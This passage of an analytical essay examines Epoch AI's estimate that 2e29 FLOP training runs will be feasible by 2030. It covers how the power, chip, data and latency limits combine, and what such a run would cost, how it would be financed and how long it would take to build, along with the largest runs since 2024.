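This match suggests that Epoch AI took the smallest of the four medians. It could instead have taken the smallest limit in each draw of the simulation and then calculated the median of those limits. Appendix A describes the model's four components but no final step that combines them, so only Epoch AI's linked code could show which method it used.

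### The smallest median and the median of the smallest

The two methods give different answers because different limits can be the lowest in different draws. In the three invented draws, the smallest of the four medians is 2e29, but the median of the bottom row is 1e29. Draw 2 has plenty of power but too little data, which the median for power doesn't reflect.

Epoch AI doesn't publish the chance that all four limits would permit a run of 2e29 FLOP, but its published numbers are enough for an approximation. Assume that each limit follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The bottom of an 80% interval is then 1.28 standard deviations below the central value. For chips, the central value is 9e29 and the bottom is 1e29, so 2e29 is

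1.28 × log(9e29 / 2e29) / log(9e29 / 1e29) ≈ 0.88

standard deviations below the center. A bell curve has 81% of its area above that point, so chips would permit the run with a probability of 81%. The same calculation for the other limits and for two smaller runs gives:

| Limit | Permits 5e28 FLOP | Permits 1e29 FLOP | Permits 2e29 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 78% | 65% | 50% |
| Chips | 95% | 90% | 81% |
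| Data | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| Latency | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| All four, if independent | 68% | 50% | 32% |

If the four limits were independent, there would be only about a 30% chance that all of them permit the on-trend run, and an even chance that they permit a run of 1e29 FLOP. Power would be the smallest limit in about six out of ten draws, and chips and data would each be the smallest in about two.

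At the other extreme, if all four limits moved together perfectly, power would be the smallest in every draw. The other three would never matter, so the probability would be 50%.

Epoch AI's simulation must fall somewhere between these extremes. Power and chips share some inputs, including the length of the run, and Epoch AI correlated the growth of the two supplies. But it correlated the data inputs only with one another. Even if power and chips were perfectly correlated, data would still rule out the run in about a fifth of the draws where power allowed it, so the run would be feasible in 40% of all draws.

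A shortage of data would not stop a larger run, so the next table includes a case without the data limit. It also includes a case with unlimited power.

| Assumption | Chance that 2e29 FLOP is feasible | Run with even odds (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four limits independent | 32% | 1e29 |
| Power and chips move together, data independent | 40% | 1.3e29 |
| Power and chips independent, no data limit | 40% | 1.4e29 |
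| All four limits move together | 50% | 2e29 |
| Unlimited power, the rest independent | 64% | 3.7e29 |

With Epoch AI's own power estimate, 2e29 FLOP is therefore up to twice the size of the run that has even odds of being feasible. That gap is about six months of growth if training compute increases 4.1-fold a year, and it is small next to the uncertainty in the limits. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval for each limit but none for the four together. If the limits are independent, the combined interval would be about 1.3e28 to 6e29 FLOP. The top is three times the headline figure and the bottom is a fifteenth of it, so the estimate could be too high by a much larger factor than it could be too low.

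### How likely is "likely"?

Epoch AI stated the same result with varying confidence. In the introduction, it wrote that runs of 2e29 FLOP "will likely be feasible" by the end of the decade. In the next sentence, it restated this as exceeding GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeds GPT-2, and called it "very likely." In the conclusion, it first wrote without qualification that such runs will be feasible, then returned to "likely."

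None of these fits a probability of 30% to 50%. If "likely" means at least a two-in-three chance, the approximation supports that word for runs of about 5e28 FLOP when the limits are independent and about 9e28 when they move together. If "very likely" means 90%, the sizes are 1.3e28 and 2e28, or roughly 650 and 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute instead of 10,000 times.

The wording may come from the discussion of power, where Epoch AI called it likely that runs "between 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP" would be possible. That range is the whole of its 80% interval for the limit, which implies a 90% chance that a run of 2e28 FLOP is feasible but only an even chance for a run of 2e29, in the middle of the range.

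The best defense of "likely" is that Epoch AI meant its supply estimates to be conservative. For instance, it relied on existing forecasts for power and left out synthetic data. It also assumed that developers would not train with 4-bit numbers, which researchers had demonstrated but might not prove useful in practice. If 4-bit training proved useful, it could raise both the power and chip limits.

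How much this helps depends on how low the estimates are. If all the limits move together, the central estimate for power has to be about twice as high, at 17 GW for one run instead of 8 GW, to raise the chance of reaching 2e29 FLOP to two in three. If power and chips are independent and data is not a hard limit, it has to be about five times as high. Both increases are large, but a developer willing to pay for new power plants might well have achieved them.

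"Very likely" is harder to defend. There are enough chips for the run in only 81% of cases, so more power alone could not raise the total to 90%. The chip estimate would also have to be conservative, and the case for that is weaker because its range already allowed output to double every year.

Later readers have mostly repeated the result without a probability. The *International AI Safety Report* reproduced Epoch AI's four ranges and concluded that runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's "appear technically feasible," while noting that the estimates were uncertain by many orders of magnitude. That is a fair summary of the central values, but it omits that the run size projected by the current trend equals the median estimate of what power supplies would allow, which implies an even chance that power would be sufficient.

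### Why power binds before chips

The power and chip limits both describe the same machines, so one can check them against each other. At 1,700 watts per H100 and with a fourfold gain in efficiency by 2030, the 100 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate for chips would need

100 million × 1,700 W / 4 ≈ 43 GW

Epoch AI's central estimate of the power available to one run was 8 GW, enough for fewer than a fifth of those chips. Powering all of them would take 43 GW, near the top of Epoch AI's power range, which was 45 GW. With 8 GW, a developer could run about 19 million H100-equivalents, close to the 20 million at the bottom of the range for chips.

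*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that draws on the estimate, links the 100 million H100-equivalents to a run of 2e29 FLOP. With 8-bit training and 40% utilization, that many chips would finish such a run in about 29 days. Epoch AI said they were enough for 9e29 FLOP, so the paper's pairing may come from confusing this figure with another 100 million, the number of chips needed worldwide for a run of 2e29 FLOP.

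The chip and power forecasts conflict when the same arithmetic is applied to the whole world. With middle values for the inputs, the world would have about 350 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030. These would need around 150 GW, even if all of them were as efficient as a 2030 chip. If half were in the United States, American AI data centers would need 75 GW, but Epoch AI's central forecast for them was only 30 GW. Companies would not keep buying chips they couldn't power, so either power would have to grow faster than forecast or chip production would have to grow more slowly.

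So far, power has been catching up. If American AI capacity reaches 100 GW, the highest of the newer projections, a 26% share of that would raise the central value for power from 2e29 to about 6.5e29 FLOP. If the relative uncertainty stayed the same, the chance of having enough power for the on-trend run would rise from 50% to about 74%. With a 10% share, the chance would be only a little above 50%.

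The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that power will likely not stop the growth of compute this decade, because current construction will likely be enough for runs of around 10 GW. But it estimates that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, and 10 GW doesn't cover the upper part of that range. The 2025 edition had put the need at only 1 to 5 GW, the amount that Epoch AI thought a single campus could supply.

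Keeping up still requires very fast construction. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives the latest growth rate of computing capacity as 2.6-fold a year. If that rate continues and chips get 26% to 40% more efficient each year, the power they need will roughly double every year. The 2024 forecast projected growth of only 47% a year.

### American power and the world's chips

Epoch AI counted power in the United States and chips worldwide. It acknowledged that developers might prefer other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, where power is easier to get approved. But it didn't include foreign power in the estimate or subtract chips located abroad from the chip limit.

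This makes power look scarcer relative to chips than it would on a consistent basis. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* assumes that the United States will keep half of the world's AI capacity. With that share, there are two ways to make the scopes match:

| Scope | Power limit (FLOP) | Chip limit (FLOP) | Chance that 2e29 is feasible, if the limits are independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
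| As published | 2e29 | 9e29 | 32% |
| Both American | 2e29 | 4.5e29 | 27% |
| Both worldwide | 4e29 | 9e29 | 42% |

Power is still the lower limit in both consistent versions, but the gap between power and chips shrinks from 4.5-fold to just over twofold. The American version suits a company that wants its whole run in one country, with short links and a single set of regulations. The worldwide version requires links across oceans, which Epoch AI did not model, and governments willing to host part of the run. A company could also move its chips to wherever it found power, if export controls allowed, so chips are probably less fixed in place than power plants.

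### Which limit comes next

Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first and chips second, which matches the order of the central values for 2030. The order in which the limits would stop the trend also depends on how fast each limit rises. The model can cover other years, according to a note in the 2024 report, but the published results are only for 2030.

Epoch AI's central values allow a rough extension of the estimate. In the central case, power for AI grows about 30% a year in 2030 and efficiency improves 28%. The stock of chips grows about 2.3-fold. The stock of data grows 7%, which allows runs about 14% larger. The latency limit does not change unless engineers reduce the delays or find ways to use larger batches.

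| Limit | Room above the trend in 2030 | Growth of the limit per year | When a trend of 4.1-fold a year reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | None | 1.7-fold | 2030 |
| Data | 8-fold | 1.14-fold | 1.6 years later |
| Chips | 4.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.6 years later |
| Latency | 100-fold | None | 3.3 years later |

Data overtakes chips in the ranking of limits because chip supply keeps growing quickly while the web grows slowly. The one-year difference is well within the uncertainty, and developers could get past the data limit with synthetic data or by wasting some compute. Still, the ranking of power first and chips second applies to the size of runs in 2030 and may not hold in later years.

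Spending can raise some of the limits more easily than others. Epoch AI thought power might be the more malleable of the two tightest limits, because the energy industry is less concentrated and the United States had added over 100 GW of power before. Chip production depends on a few companies, capital-intensive new factories, and highly specialized workers. Epoch AI's September 2025 report on AI in 2030 lists "chips or energy" as possible supply bottlenecks without ranking them. If developers build enough power, the next-lowest central value is the 9e29 FLOP for chips. But data could still be scarcer than chips in any given draw, so the run with even odds of being feasible would be about 3.7e29 FLOP, less than twice the original estimate.

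## Feasible size, on-trend size and expected size

The figure of 2e29 FLOP can refer to three different claims about 2030: that training runs would reach that size if they kept growing at their past rate, that supplies would let one developer carry out such a run, and that some developer will do it. In 2024 Epoch AI argued for the first two claims but not the third. It wrote that runs of this size "will likely be feasible" and described the advances that might follow "if pursued." It said that whether developers pursued such runs would depend on their "willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars," and that a thorough analysis of that willingness was "beyond the scope of this report."

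Different events would change the three sizes. An earthquake that closed Taiwan's chip factories would reduce the feasible size but not the on-trend size, which only extrapolates from past runs. If investors lost interest in AI, the expected size, which is the one developers will probably choose, would fall straight away. The on-trend size would again stay the same, and the feasible size would stay mostly intact for a while because of the factories and power stations already under construction.

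Getting from the feasible size to a prediction therefore takes one more premise, which is that somebody will be willing to pay.

### What the run would cost

In a note, Epoch AI priced a cluster that could reach 2e29 FLOP in three months. At 40% utilization, this takes about 30 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that leading chips would get 44% faster and 10% more expensive each year. With the $30,000 it used elsewhere as the price of an H100, six years of those changes give:

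30 million ÷ 1.44⁶ ≈ 3.4 million chips

$30,000 × 1.10⁶ ≈ $53,000 per chip

3.4 million × $53,000 ≈ $180 billion

Epoch AI's own cost estimate is around $200 billion, or roughly half that for a run twice as long. A two-month run would need a cluster costing about $300 billion. These amounts cover computing hardware but not buildings or power plants.

The assumptions imply that performance per dollar improves by 31% a year. Epoch AI now reports a gain of 49% a year since 2023. If that rate had applied from 2024 and continued to 2030, the three-month cluster would cost only about $80 billion. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

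A developer can use the cluster for other work afterwards, so the run costs much less than the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, at rental prices of about $2 an hour. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 400 times larger, so it would cost about $200 billion at 2025 prices, which matches the price of the cluster only by coincidence. If compute per dollar improves by 31% a year for five years, the cost falls to about $50 billion. At 49% a year, it falls to about $27 billion.

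Spending on the largest runs was growing about 2.5-fold a year when Epoch AI published its estimate. Five years of growth at that rate from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025 would bring spending to $48 billion, almost exactly what the run would cost with 31% gains. So the missing premise is roughly that some developer will spend 100 times as much on one run in 2030 as xAI spent on Grok 4, and will have access to a cluster worth about $200 billion.

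### Whether the returns could justify it

People earn about $60 trillion a year from their labor. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that if AI could effectively substitute for human workers, it would make economic sense to invest trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that income. One percent of it is $600 billion a year, three times the price of the cluster.

The condition matters because nobody knows whether a run of 2e29 FLOP would produce AI that can replace workers. Investors would also have to expect to keep some of the gains. If several labs built such AI at about the same time, competition would shift much of the benefit to customers. An investor who expected to keep 0.1% of labor income, or $60 billion a year, would need more than three years to recover $200 billion, even before paying for electricity and staff. By then, newer chips would outperform much of the hardware.

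Epoch AI's Appendix F estimates what an economy as a whole should be willing to pay. It assumes that people's consumption stays constant until automation arrives in year *T* and is unlimited from then on. Each year before automation counts as a loss, which is larger when consumption is lower, and later years count as zero. The model discounts each year by a factor β relative to the one before, and a number γ sets how much people mind consuming less. If automation could arrive in year *T*₁ instead of year *T*₂, people would accept a cut in their consumption to this fraction of its former level:

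((1 − β^(*T*₁+1)) / (1 − β^(*T*₂+1)))^(1/γ)

With a discount rate of 2% (β = 0.98), γ = 1, and automation in 20 years instead of 30, the fraction is 0.74, so people would give up 26% of their consumption every year to have automation ten years sooner. In the United States, that is about $4.7 trillion a year.

Epoch AI calls these assumptions aggressive and offers the result only as an illustration. The result is also a poor guide to what a company would pay, because it includes everything society gains, not just the part a company can charge for. It also covers the value of ten years of progress toward full automation, and any one training run might contribute a little or a lot to that progress.

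This kind of reasoning tends to imply far more investment than anyone has made. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI noted that GATE, an economic model of AI automation, puts the current optimal investment at $25 trillion, and called that prediction dubious. The returns are too uncertain for investors to act on that figure. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

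The 2024 report also listed more modest signs that might persuade investors, such as a new generation of models earning over $20 billion in its first year. Revenue has grown at least that fast. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February 2026. These figures cover whole companies rather than one generation of models, so they don't quite match the report's example, but they make a $50 billion run in 2030 seem much more plausible than it did in 2024.

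### Better uses for the same chips

A developer with enough chips for a very large training run may still benefit more from using them in other ways. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

Epoch AI explained this with rough numbers. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, the later stages of refinement, then the post-training techniques behind reasoning models would let it get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Using those techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have improved it further, but would have taken more experiments and specialized data than OpenAI had, while it was under pressure from competitors to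 release something.

Epoch AI expected this pause in growth to be short because post-training was expanding so quickly that it would soon make up much of the total compute. After that, developers could expand post-training only by making the whole run larger. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

Larger runs have not always produced better models. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had found. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said developers need to get the algorithms right through experiments before they commit to a long and costly run.

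Those experiments take up most of the research budget. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing. At that share, a lab that spent $50 billion on final runs would spend about $520 billion on all its research computing. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing of every kind in 2026. The estimate of the feasible size assumes that a lab would put a much larger share of its budget into one run. A lab could do this, but it would be a big change from how labs work now.

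Training runs compete with paying customers for the same chips. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of GPU time rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI rushed to secure more computing. As that price rises, a lab gives up more by setting chips aside for training.

### Finance and lead times

Few AI labs could buy a $200 billion cluster with their own money. Anthropic's expansion is a test of how much they can raise from others. Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion when it announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the project. A company created for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which it will lease to Anthropic for five years. Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion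 to build five data centers.

The lenders wanted protection in case Anthropic stopped paying. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of that part. They asked for 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion because Broadcom doesn't guarantee it and it is repaid last. Google gave similar support for the data centers.

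Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing at leading labs. That seems right for deals the size of the TPU deal, but a $200 billion cluster would be about six times as large. If it were financed in the same proportions, its suppliers would have to guarantee over $170 billion of debt. The companies behind the TPU deal describe it as the start of a program to finance more than 20 GW of computing through 2028, although several labs would share that computing.

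The time needed to build everything could be a bigger obstacle. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI looked at lead times, meaning the time from planning a new AI model to releasing it. As labs need more computing, they have to start further back in the supply chain:

| What the lab's expansion requires | Investment in computing | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
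| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, so Epoch AI expected them to scale up about tenfold at a time, checking the returns before each step. Longer lead times make them wait longer for those returns. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected one around 2035 because of the accumulated delays. It said the true effect of these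 delays might be about half as large.

Epoch AI thought this slowdown would probably come soon, but it has not shown up in spending yet. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic's lenders also committed much of their money before its revenue jumped in 2026, although they pay out the TPU loan in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

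The lead-time argument may still matter for 2030. It mainly concerns a lab's total computing power, and Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share of that power. The longest delays also come at larger scales than labs have reached. A $200 billion cluster falls between the last two rows of the table, so its lead time is probably three to four years. A developer that wants one running by early 2030 would have to commit to it in 2026 or soon after.

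Total spending could also become a constraint. Investment in AI chips and data centers is nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI, and already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. For now, the leading labs can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Once they use most of the supply, fourfold growth would require total investment to more than double every year. If investment doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or 7% to 8% of today's world output.

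### Why runs could exceed 2e29 FLOP

Supplies limit how large a training run can be, but 2e29 FLOP is only an estimate of that limit. It is based on cautious assumptions that some newer power projections already exceed.

The estimate also treats the supplies mostly as given, although they depend partly on what developers will pay. If AI revenues are high enough to justify a $200 billion cluster, they will probably also pay for more turbines and chip factories than the forecasts assumed, and the feasible size will rise. But if developers show little interest in very large runs, suppliers may never build the capacity they would need.

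### The largest runs since 2024

The table compares the trend with estimates for actual runs. The trend line starts from Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and grows 4.1-fold a year, reaching 1e27 FLOP in late 2026. Most of the estimates come from a mid-2025 list by Epoch AI and from *Power & grid demand*, a website that reproduces later figures from Epoch AI's database in rounded form. Where the two differ, the table gives both. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from The New York Times, as cited by Parekh.

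| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Trend line at that date | Compared with the trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3e26 or 4.6e26 | 9e25 | About 4 or 5 times |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6e25 or 4e26 | 9e25 | 0.7 or 4.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | 1.2e26 | 1.2 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 1.6e26 | 3 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6e25 | 1.6e26 | 0.4 times |
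| GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | Nearly 1e27 | About 1e27 | About the same |

In 2025 xAI was well ahead of the trend. The estimates for other developers are much less certain. For example, the two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of six. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In tests, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

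There is little evidence for 2026, because developers of closed models have published few details since early 2025. Grok 4's training run is still the largest for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, but there may well have been larger ones. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the largest runs are close to the 2024 trend line, and Epoch AI was right that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. Even then, the record has only doubled since Grok 4, over more than a year.

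The largest training runs would have to grow 3.8-fold a year to get from 1e27 FLOP at the end of 2026 to 2e29 FLOP at the end of 2030. If they only doubled in size each year, they would reach 1.6e28 FLOP, a twelfth of the on-trend size.

Model names have become a misleading guide to training compute. OpenAI used to increase compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT, so in 2024 Epoch AI used "GPT-6 equivalent model" to mean one trained with 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra was apparently trained with about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4.

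Developers have the hardware for much larger runs than these. In three months at 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, Colossus 2, with its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could complete a run of

1.5 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7.9 million s ≈ 9e27 FLOP

That is about nine times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of Colossus 2 probably came online too late for models released in 2026, and Anthropic rents part of it. But capacity should stay ahead of the trend in the near future. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to have capacity for over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.7e27 FLOP a month, so this one site could do a run of the on-trend size for that date in about a month.

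### What a smaller run in 2030 would show

If the largest training run of 2030 used 3e28 FLOP, the growth trend would have broken and a prediction of 2e29 would have been wrong. Epoch AI's claim about feasibility could still be right, depending on why the run was no larger. If a lab had 10 GW of working data centers but used most of them to serve customers, it could have done a larger run and chose not to. The supply estimate would have been too high if labs had ordered the chips and turbines for a larger run and were still waiting for them.

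The two explanations will often be hard to separate, because scarcity can lead a developer to choose a smaller run. A shortage of chips raises their price, and the larger run may then cost too much.

A simpler test is whether any lab has enough computing power to complete 2e29 FLOP in nine months, whatever it uses the chips for. That takes about 11 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If its computing power kept growing about fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it had been, it would pass 11 million during 2027. If it only doubled each year, it would get there in late 2028. So if no one has trained a model with 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the most likely reason is that labs had other uses for their chips.

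### From possible to expected

Other writers have mostly repeated the estimate as a statement about supply. The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026 describe 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute as possible, based on the limit on chips. That figure is ten times Epoch AI's overall result because it leaves out the tighter limit on power.

Epoch AI's later paper *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects investment in the largest training cluster under three scenarios. The table's last column converts these amounts into run sizes using the 2024 cost estimate of $200 billion for 2e29 FLOP in three months.

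| Scenario | What happens | Largest cluster in 2030 | First run above 1e28 FLOP | Approximate largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | Progress disappoints and investment levels off | $30 billion | 2029 | 3e28 |
| Median | Past growth in investment continues | $200 billion | 2028 | 2e29 |
| Aggressive | Investors expect widespread automation soon | $1 trillion | 2027 | 1e30 |

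These scenarios are the closest Epoch AI has come to publishing an expected size. It originally set the median scenario at $300 billion and the aggressive one at $2 trillion, but lowered both after finding that the projected training runs together would need an unreasonable amount of power. In March 2025 it also asked 13 of its staff for forecasts, and their average for 2028 roughly matched the scenarios.

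The median scenario is a prediction as well as a claim about feasibility. Epoch AI expected that the trend "can and will continue until 2030" because AI companies' revenue had recently been growing about as fast as investment in the largest clusters. On its *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI lists the growth of training compute, costs and data centers and writes, without giving a reason, that "these trends appear set to continue through 2030."

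Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis of the leading labs' computing, sounded less confident and expected a change within a few years. He saw no reason for progress to stop abruptly in 2029, because labs could keep adding chips even if annual spending stopped growing. But he concluded that growth in compute at the recent pace "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon."
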